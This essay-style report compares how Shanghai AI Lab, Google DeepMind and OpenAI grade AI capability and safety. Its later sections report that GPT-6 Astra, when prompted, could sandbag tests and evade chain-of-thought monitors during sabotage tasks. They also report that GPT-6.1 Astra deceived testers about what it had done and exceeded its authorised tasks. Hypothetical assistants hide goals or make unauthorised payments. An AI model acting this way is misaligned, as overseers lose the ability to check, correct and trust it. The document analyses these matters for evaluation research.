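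In *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, 范 and 江 (2026) quote Zhou as saying that he now compares development and safety to climbing a mountain rather than to a tug-of-war. In his comparison, climbers should make sure of their footing at each step, neither ignoring danger to reach the summit nor standing still for the sake of safety. This doesn't require a common scale for safety and capability, because a climber can check a foothold without asking whether she has gained as much safety as height. His rule is closer to a required check at every step than to a line with a particular slope, though someone still has to decide when a foothold is good enough.

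### A plot that slopes down

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published two reports that cite the law and plot models on axes for capability and safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven areas of risk, from cyberattacks to self-replication. It sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines, which no model crossed, mark intolerable risk.

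For the capability axis, the researchers rescaled each benchmark so that the worst model tested got 0 and the best got 1:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

They averaged general benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, and gave this average half the weight. The other half came from benchmarks in the area of risk, which for cyberattacks meant four tests of knowledge about security and computer operations. The safety axis for one cyber experiment was

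safety = 1 − share of CyBench challenges solved.

CyBench has 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 25% of them, so its safety score was 0.75. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22.5% and scored 0.775. Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, solved none and scored a perfect 1. Across the whole plot, the more capable models had lower safety scores, which the report describes as an "inherent trade-off".

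The tests show that models that are better at other tasks also tend to be better at hacking. Switching on Qwen-3-32b's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, raised its success rate from 5% to 17.5%. But the safety axis here measures hacking capability in reverse, so a model that hacks better is rated less safe. The researchers told each agent that it was a skilled security professional and asked it to solve the puzzles in a sandbox built for the purpose, so a model that solved them was following instructions. Its success doesn't show whether it would refuse to help a criminal or would attack anyone unprompted.

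A measure of hacking ability is still useful to an official who follows Shevlane and colleagues' heuristic of assuming misuse, but it doesn't measure conduct. If safety is measured by failure at CyBench, a developer can follow the 45-degree line only by making a model worse at hacking as it gets better at nearly everything else. The safety score would not improve if the developer monitored users or restricted access, though these are more practical ways to make a skilled model safer.

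The meaning of "safety" also varies within the report. The tests for biological and chemical hazards measure both what a model knows and how often it refuses to share it. The deception tests check whether a model under pressure makes statements that contradict its beliefs. Refusal and honesty are propensities, so a score based on them could rise with capability.

The capability axis has a problem too, because a model's position on it depends on which other models are in the sample. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores ran from 25.2% to 77.8%. GPT-4o got 50%, which rescales to 0.47. If the sample had also included a model that scored 95%, GPT-4o's rescaled score would have been 0.36. Rescaled scores are fine for comparing models at one point in time, but they can't show whether a developer has stayed on the diagonal over several years.

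### A plot that slopes up

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to move a model along the 45° line. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba that handles text and images. They first trained it on long chains of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, with separate "verifier" models scoring its answers for safety, values and knowledge. Their plot of the model at successive stages of training shows safety and capability rising together.

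The safety scores in this table are averages over four tests. Some check that a model rejects harmful requests, and others check that it doesn't refuse innocent ones. FLAMES is a separate test of values that uses adversarial prompts in Chinese, and the table shows the percentage of answers that were completely harmless. The capability scores are averages over five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

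| Model | Capability | Safety | FLAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 38.1 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.7 | 36.6 |

Whether a model meets the AI-45° Law depends on which test is used for the vertical axis. If these percentages are taken at face value, five of the six models are above a diagonal drawn from zero on the safety tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is just below it. By that measure, the industry would be doing rather well. But on FLAMES, all six are below the line, including SafeWork-R1.

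The slope also depends on which tests are used. From the base model to SafeWork-R1, capability rose by 7.7 points and safety by 25.8, a slope of about 73 degrees. On one part of M³oralBench, which tests moral judgement with images, the score fell from 75.7 to 70.9, so a plot using only that part to measure safety would slope down. The researchers also report that accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, which they call no significant drop. An 11-point fall looks significant for an assistant that people rely on to follow instructions, and including IFEval in the capability average would cut the gain from 7.7 points to less than 5.

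SafeWork-R1 is nevertheless good evidence that training can improve a model's answers to safety tests without making it worse at difficult reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model became safer in general. The safety verifier, whose scores guided SafeWork-R1's reinforcement learning, was trained on data with risk categories chosen to be consistent with evaluation benchmarks. The model may therefore have learned to give the kinds of answer that score well on such tests. In a further test, which used several turns of conversation to try to draw out harmful answers, SafeWork-R1 stayed harmless in 90.2% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the base model. However, these results were scored by the laboratory's own safety verifier, and people who read some of the conversations found that it had sometimes given low harmfulness scores to answers with harmful content.

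The two reports are compatible, although one describes a trade-off and the other claims that safety and capability can rise together. The first measured what models could do if someone used them for hacking, and the second measured how a model responded to risky questions. A model could easily get better at both hacking and refusing, which would move it down on the first report's plot and up on the second's.

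*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updates the risk report with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It still names the law as a guide but omits the kind of general-capability testing chapter found in the 2025 report. In its most relevant result, a method of training models to resist manipulation reduced how far their opinions shifted under persuasion by up to 62%, without degrading general capabilities.

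### Are there really two axes?

Slides based on Shanghai AI Lab's *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (2025) contrast "safety as add-on" with "safety as capability". Treating safety as a capability makes sense in engineering, since developers who build it in from the start may have less to patch later, but it would be a mistake in measurement. If recognising a dangerous request counts as a capability, and safety tests mostly check for that, then both axes partly measure the same thing and will tend to rise together whether or not the model's conduct improves.

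Keeping two numbers does preserve something that a single number loses. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) shows how, because its dashboard lets users merge the two. It combines a safety score s with a capability index c, using a weight w that the user chooses:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

If w is 0, only safety counts, and if w is 1, the least capable model gets the best score. Suppose one invented model scores 80 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 50 and 20. With w at one half, both get a combined score of about 63. On a graph of safety against capability, they would be far apart. A buyer could see that the first behaves well and can do a fair amount, while the second behaves worse and can't do much. An official could also see which one would become dangerous if it got more capable without behaving better.

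A graph with two axes hides differences between individual test scores, because each axis shows an average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 for accepting harmless prompts and 70.5 on another safety test, but the graph shows only its safety average of 81.6. The Tong Test's profile has the same weakness because it reduces value to one number.

### Alignment alongside the levels

The survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) divides AGI into three levels, called embryonic, superhuman and ultimate. It describes them by how systems perform compared with people and how much people are still involved in developing them, and places current systems at the embryonic level. It also discusses alignment, and its roadmap calls for "prioritizing responsible development alongside capability advancements".

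The word "alongside" suggests that alignment accompanies the levels but doesn't determine them. A system that outperformed people but deceived them would presumably still count as superhuman AGI, though a badly developed one. As in Yang and colleagues' graph, a system can become more capable without becoming safer. The survey's levels are less informative than the graph, however, because they don't show how aligned a system at each level is, which would have to be assessed separately.

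### Does "trustworthy AGI" redefine AGI?

Taken literally, Yang and colleagues' phrase "trustworthy AGI" doesn't bring values back into the definition of AGI, though one might object that the adjective does. An untrustworthy AGI is still an AGI, just as a car with bad brakes is still a car. The graph would show such an AGI far to the right and near the bottom, which is where people should look for trouble.

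The five levels make the objection stronger. Someone who hears that a system has reached "level 2 of trustworthy AGI" could easily think it has reached the second level of AGI, when it might be a narrow program for checking invoices, with reliable perception and reasoning but no general ability. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A company might truthfully say that trustworthy AGI is decades away, and the public might conclude that AGI is too, even though a very capable system that nobody should trust is already running. Trustworthy AGI can't arrive before AGI if both have the same capability threshold, so forecasters should say which of the two they mean.

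## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: capability graded alone

An untrustworthy AI system could in principle reach the top of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. The laboratory first released the scheme in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the conference version, *Position*, in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. From these they drew six principles for a good definition, and they designed the levels to fit them.

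### Performance and generality

Each level combines performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The same performance levels apply to narrow systems, which do one clearly defined job.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
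| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold |

From level 2 upwards, an assessor compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to perform at the stated level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they placed it at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They think level 2, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. Models have improved a great deal since 2023,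 so ChatGPT's placement is a poor guide to current ones.

How many tasks is "most"? The rule for a general system can be written as the highest level L for which

(tasks on which the system reaches percentile p_L) / (all tasks) ≥ q,

where p_L is the percentile for that level and q is the share of tasks required. Morris and colleagues leave q open. They describe a level as the minimum performance over most tasks, but they also expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%.

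The difference between those two descriptions can change a system's level. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 20th on one. If q is 50%, the system is at level 4. If q is 90%, it is at level 2, and if q is 100%, it is at level 1. Two forecasters who agree on what the system will be able to do could therefore place it three levels apart because they use different values of q.

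Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, and they don't specify the tasks themselves, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, since it only takes tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A ladder can therefore be hard to forecast with even if it leaves values out. Adding a value score would not settle q, and the score's own weight would be disputed.

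### Autonomy has a scale of its own

The risk from a system depends heavily on how people use it, so Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 people do everything themselves, and at level 1 they use AI as a tool for small parts of a job. At the levels in between, AI acts as a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work with human guidance. The row for level 5 contains the following:

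- **Role:** AI as an agent, fully autonomous.
- **Example:** an AI-powered personal assistant that acts on its own.
- **AGI levels likely to make it workable:** Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence.
- **Risks introduced:** misalignment and concentration of power.

Suppose the bank customer uses a model at AGI level 4 to check the spelling in her letters. The model is a tool, and the main danger is that her own spelling gets worse. If she then gives it control of her account and stops looking at what it does, it becomes an agent, and it could empty the account if it is misaligned. The model is at level 4 in both cases, so we could correctly predict the year level 4 arrives and still not know which of these risks people will face that year.

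More capable AI can be given more autonomy, but people can choose to give it less. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone may want to drive for pleasure or have to drive to pass a licence exam.

The autonomy scale contains an assumption about values. According to Morris and colleagues, the definition of level 5 implies that the AI can act in an aligned way without constant oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet their table lists misalignment as a risk at that level. Most likely, level 5 describes what people expect when they hand over control, and misalignment is what happens if that expectation is wrong. Still, a customer told that an assistant operates at "autonomy level 5" might take this as a fact about its permissions or as an assurance about its conduct. The scale would be clearer if it recorded only permissions.

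### What the two principles rule out

Two of the six principles are the main reason the AGI grade leaves out safety. One is to focus on "capabilities, not processes", so a system's level depends on what it can accomplish and not on how it does so. The system needn't think as people do, be conscious or have feelings. The reason is partly practical, since scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine but can check whether it solved a problem.

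Most misconduct isn't a process in this sense. If the bank assistant pays an invoice without permission, the customer can see the payment on her statement without knowing how the assistant works. The principle excludes her complaint because the ladder grades what the assistant can do, and her complaint is about what it does.

Hidden goals are closer to processes. An assistant that intends to steal from an account might behave perfectly for a year while it waits for the balance to grow, and an assessor might have to examine its internal workings to find out. Morris and colleagues say that advances in interpretability, the study of those workings, could make measures of process practical and relevant to future definitions of AGI. Their reason for ignoring processes is therefore at least partly provisional.

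The other principle is "potential, not deployment". Once a system has shown that it can do the required tasks, it counts as AGI even if nobody has released it. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a definition that requires a system to have replaced human workers depends on deployment, while one that requires only the ability to replace them does not. They avoid requiring deployment because it brings in legal and social obstacles, as well as ethical and safety concerns.

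Although this principle mentions safety, it mainly excludes what a system is permitted to do rather than how well aligned it is. Suppose a regulator bans an assistant from handling bank accounts even though it behaves well in every test. The ban doesn't make the assistant less capable, and the principle rightly prevents it from losing a level. Now suppose an unreleased assistant makes unauthorised payments with fake money in a sealed test environment. Its developer has discovered this without deploying anything, so a rule against requiring deployment gives no reason to ignore the misconduct.

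The claim that performing the tasks is *sufficient* for AGI keeps that misconduct out of the grade. If so, good conduct can't be a further condition, but it could still be part of a task. An assistant asked to pay ten invoices can pass by paying them correctly, even if it also makes payments nobody authorised. If the task is to run an account for a month as a good bookkeeper would, every unauthorised payment is an error. So although the grade officially excludes alignment, the choice of tasks determines how much alignment it measures.

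### Values that return through the tasks

Morris and colleagues want the tasks to be realistic and to have economic, social or artistic value to people. They also want tests to approximate the performance people get in actual use. For example, they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as an Expert narrow system, but they say it may only be Competent in practice because most users find it too hard to write the prompts that produce its best work.

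This is in tension with grading potential. When a test measures what ordinary users get, an assistant that oversteps its permission or refuses reasonable requests will do worse than an equally skilled one with better habits. Those habits will matter much less if the test measures the best result an expert can get from the system. Both kinds of test are useful, but a developer who reports a level should say which kind produced it.

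Values can also re-enter the framework through metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that generality requires, and they say it is necessary for alignment. This skill is worth testing because an assistant that can't tell a routine bill from a suspicious one can't know when to stop and ask.

But a system that knows when to ask may still not ask. Suppose an assessor gives the bank assistant 100 invoices, ten of which the customer would want to see before paying. The assistant marks all ten when told to mark the doubtful ones, but pays eight of them without asking when left to run the account. A benchmark with only the marking exercise would measure a capability, which is what the ladder is meant to grade. A benchmark with only the account exercise would mix the capability with a propensity,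 so the assessor couldn't tell whether a low score came from ignorance or recklessness. She could tell if she ran both exercises and reported both scores.

Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills can matter for safety. For example, strong knowledge of chemical engineering may be dangerous in a system that doesn't yet have strong ethical reasoning. A single level doesn't show this gap, since a system skilled only in chemistry and one skilled only in ethical reasoning could both be at level 1. They recommend that developers document the mixture of levels a system shows on different tasks. This would show whether a system lacks ethical reasoning, but not whether a system capable of ethical reasoning acts on it.

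### Ten faculties and a human sample

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI, Burnell and colleagues try to supply some of the measurement that Levels of AGI lacks. Several of them, including Morris, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also co-wrote Levels of AGI. The framework lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

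Assessors first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private test items so that it can't have seen the answers in training. An independent party audits the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the assessors calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but it would probably struggle in some if it fell below the median on any of them.

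These percentiles differ from the ladder's because they compare a system with adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose one in 200 adults with that education can prepare a company's accounts. A system that does this better than everyone who never learned how, but worse than everyone who did, would outperform 99.5% of the general sample and none of the skilled adults. The difference is much smaller for a faculty such as attention, which nearly everyone exercises. Burnell and colleagues say that even a 99th-percentile result on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do. A forecaster should therefore not treat "99th percentile" in the framework as equivalent to level 4.

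Social cognition is the faculty that sounds most like having good values. Burnell and colleagues include in it reading social cues, working out what others believe and want, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating. They also include deception and persuasion, noting that each could be considered harmful depending on the context. An assistant that got better at deceiving people would therefore score higher on social cognition.

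This is appropriate for a capability scale. Morris and colleagues lean toward testing dangerous abilities because most of them have good uses as well as bad ones and an assessor can test them in isolation from the outside world. They concede that if such tests were public, malicious people could use them to train more dangerous systems.

However, a very honest assistant may refuse to mislead anyone, even in a test of deception. If the assessor records the refusal as a failure, the assistant's good conduct lowers its capability score. A game such as poker might avoid this problem, because all the players have agreed to be bluffed. A similar problem arises because Burnell and colleagues chose to test the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. If a developer adds a filter that blocks questions about chemistry, the product may appear to know less chemistry, although the underlying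 model hasn't changed.

The framework leaves out propensities, including alignment with human values, though Burnell and colleagues call for robust tools to evaluate them. The omission matters even to someone who cares only about performance, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better when they included propensities.

Burnell and colleagues also suggest that propensities can be understood relative to a human baseline. This may help describe a system, but a percentile wouldn't work as a grade, because more of a propensity isn't always better. Matching the human average also might not be enough, since an assistant that ran a million accounts would be alarming even if it embezzled no more often than the average bookkeeper.

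The tools for measuring the borderline faculties are also among the least developed. When the framework came out, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. Social cognition and metacognition were both among the five, along with learning, attention and executive functions.

### A safety plan that borrows a level

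In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the levels to describe the kind of system they are preparing for, choosing level 4, "Exceptional AGI", for illustration. They explain that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so the risks don't begin at any particular level. This claim is more cautious than that of the Levels of AGI paper, which suggests that the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at levels 4 and 5.

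The level describes the system, and the plan then deals with the risks under four headings that have nothing to do with levels. The bank assistant could cause harm in each of these ways:

- **Misuse:** a thief tells it to empty other people's accounts.
- **Misalignment:** it hides unauthorised payments that it knows its developer would forbid.
- **Mistakes:** it pays the wrong company because two have the same name.
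- **Structural risks:** thousands of assistants move their customers' money out of a bank at once, and the bank collapses although no single assistant did anything wrong.

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and think structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

Greater capability reduces some of these risks and increases others. Shah and colleagues list it as a remedy for mistakes, since a better assistant will notice that the two companies are different. But it also makes the assistant more useful to a thief and harder for people to supervise. A mixed scale would have to combine these opposing effects into one grade.

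Their definition of misalignment covers more than deliberate deceit. It includes any harm that comes from something in the system or its training that its designers wouldn't endorse, such as a bias the system can't put into words. A joke about death that upsets a user is a mistake rather than misalignment if nobody told the system that she was at a funeral. The standard is what the designers intended, so an assistant built to steer customers into expensive loans would be aligned in this sense, even if the customers resented it. Judging whether a system fits human values more widely would require a further assessment.

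Capability scores still matter to the safety plan. A developer can use capability tests to argue that a system is safe because it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of the time but might soon stop applying. A developer would then need evidence that people can catch and correct the system's misbehaviour, that its training gave it the right goals, or that researchers understand it well enough to certify it as safe.

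The case for keeping the two assessments apart is strong, but it assumes that someone does the safety assessment. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as a research agenda with many open problems. Until researchers solve more of them, a level 4 system could have an impressive capability result but a much less thorough safety report.

### Whose values are in the ladder?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition of AGI is free of values. Calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly praises it, much as calling someone healthy does. Anyone who defines intelligence must therefore decide which abilities are worth having, and people with different political, social and ethical commitments will decide differently.

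The 2023 version of "Levels of AGI" aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. That goal involves value judgments, because the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks, and choosing a scale for risks means deciding which risks matter most. The framework also counts tasks with social or artistic value, judges results instead of human-like processes, and leaves physical tasks out of the requirements.

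Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the omission of physical tasks unexplained. That is a little harsh on the current version of the levels, because Morris and colleagues note that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind. But a lag in robotics is a poor reason to leave physical work out of a definition of general intelligence, and the choice can change the result. A system that can do nine out of ten office tasks can do most of the list. If the list also includes ten physical tasks, such as changing a dressing or mending a pipe, and the system can do none of them, it can do only nine out of twenty, which is less than half.

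These values belong to the people who define the scale, whereas the Tong Test tries to assess the values of the system being graded. Morris and colleagues' view that artistic work matters affects which tasks a system must do, but a system gets no credit for sharing that view.

Morris and colleagues come closest to connecting capability with alignment when they discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, which would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. They object that a target of profit alone might introduce alignment risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that minimising such risks is an unstated aim of the ladder. They are right that a concern for safety influenced the choice of how to measure capability. However, the objection is about what a profit target might encourage, and Morris and colleagues still don't rank an aligned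 system higher than a misaligned one with the same abilities.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the assumption that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has, which they link to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing and to disagree with goals that people assign. Levels based on that definition would have to assess something close to the system's own values. Someone would also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, which is at least as contentious as choosing between office work and plumbing.

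The criticism therefore undermines one defence of the capability-only ladder, that it is objective because it leaves values out. The results still aren't arbitrary, because once people have agreed on the tasks, the human sample and the pass mark, whether a system reaches the 90th percentile is a question of fact. The criticism also doesn't show that alignment should count toward the level, since a mixed scale would keep all the contested choices about tasks and add more about conduct. A better defence of the ladder is that people can use it to judge what a system could do in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals, which doesn't require the ladder to be value-neutral.

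It matters who designs the ladder. Google DeepMind wrote it and also builds systems that would be graded on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares an AGI definition whose author profits from a particular verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if it is technically sound. Morris and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They say one reason they don't propose a benchmark themselves is that it needs views from other organisations and disciplines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to go further by involving people whom AI is likely to affect, because publishing the reasons for a choice does little for those who lack the expertise to propose an alternative. The ladder could still grade capability alone if people such as nurses and plumbers helped to choose the tasks.

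## OpenAI's Astra models: capability and alignment judged separately

Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI defines AGI by what a system can do. Its charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter uses the term "value-aligned" only in a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The term describes the project rather than the system, and its inclusion suggests that a project without good values could also build AGI.

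OpenAI has also had a ladder of its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), citing Bloomberg, lists five levels that the company had defined internally:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve problems as well as people do.
3. Agents can take actions.
4. Innovators can help with inventions.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organization.

An assistant that pays invoices without permission would be just as much an agent as one that asks first. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale. OpenAI's charter doesn't settle this, since a system might outperform people at most valuable work before it could run a whole organization. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, don't place the model at any of the five levels, so the scale is now mainly of historical interest.

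### What a Critical rating means

OpenAI did rate Astra on another scale, its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the areas with established safety protocols include biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second group covers risks that OpenAI understood less well, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

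OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so.

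Both conditions concern ability, so the rating isn't a grade for alignment. Astra would still be Critical if it behaved perfectly for a year, while a model that lied constantly but couldn't hack anything would not be. The rating can still justify closer monitoring, just as a bank has good reason to keep a closer watch on employees who know the vault combination, though knowing it doesn't count against their honesty.

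Alignment matters once OpenAI has to choose safeguards. OpenAI considers two ways a Critical model could cause severe harm. A criminal might use it, or the model might take unauthorised actions on its own. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and restricted access to its most advanced cyber skills. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on alignment training, backed by monitors that can stop the model.

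### Two scores on the same benchmark

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, much of the debate about AGI concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

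ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra's scores at four settings for how much it reasons were:

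| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depends heavily on the effort setting with the Standard harness, but hardly changes with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games, and that much of its difficulty with the Standard harness was in keeping track of what it had learned. Whether that difficulty should count against it depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and also uses that harness to compare models from different companies. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software may care more about the Provider Adapter score.

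OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large gain. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

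### Had AGI arrived?

At the launch briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. It did find Astra efficient: with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. About 500 members of the public were tested, and the median for each level included only those who finished it.

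OpenAI's charter sets a different test, and the launch results also don't show whether Astra meets it. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These scores show progress over Sol, but they don't measure Astra against human workers, and OpenAI didn't convert them into a share of the economy's valuable work.

Brockman and ARC Prize disagreed about how much Astra's abilities proved. Neither based its argument on how well Astra behaved, although OpenAI published alignment results the same day.

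### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's launch page calls Astra its most aligned model and gives the alignment results a table of their own. In these tests, a lower percentage is better:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes in computer-use tasks | 2.4% | 22.0% |
| Going beyond the authorised target when a cyber task is very hard or impossible | 0.0% | 48.2% |
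| Misleading claims about its own capabilities | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The computer-use test also covered Anthropic's models, whose best result was 9.5%. Astra could do more harm than Sol if it tried, but was apparently less inclined to try. A single grade combining capability and alignment could have hidden both changes.

The alignment results call for some caution because OpenAI designed and ran most of these tests itself, and some of the figures aren't very stable. *Path to Astra* gives Sol's rate of going beyond the authorised target as 56%, but the launch page two days later gives 48% for what looks like the same test. The revision log of Astra's system card (a developer's report on a model's safety testing) shows that on September 22 OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. If alignment had counted toward an AGI level, the level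 might have changed that day without any change to the model.

Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors look for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

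These findings don't show that Astra is badly aligned, because the researchers had told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But evidence of good behaviour is weaker if a model could hide bad behaviour, and a low capability score is less reliable if a model could deliberately underperform. Neither an ability level nor a value level would record how well people can check a system.

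### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* ("OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra before launch"), which draws on Reuters, adds that OpenAI gave no new release date.

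According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed less "model laziness", such as giving up when a task got hard. Jain also told reporters that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

The hill-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for propensities shows how such a trade-off could arise. Suppose persistence has a lower limit of −1 and an upper limit of 1, with a steepness of 2, and leave out the scaling factor. These numbers are invented. For a model with persistence θ,

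P(success) = σ(2(θ + 1)) · σ(2(1 − θ)),

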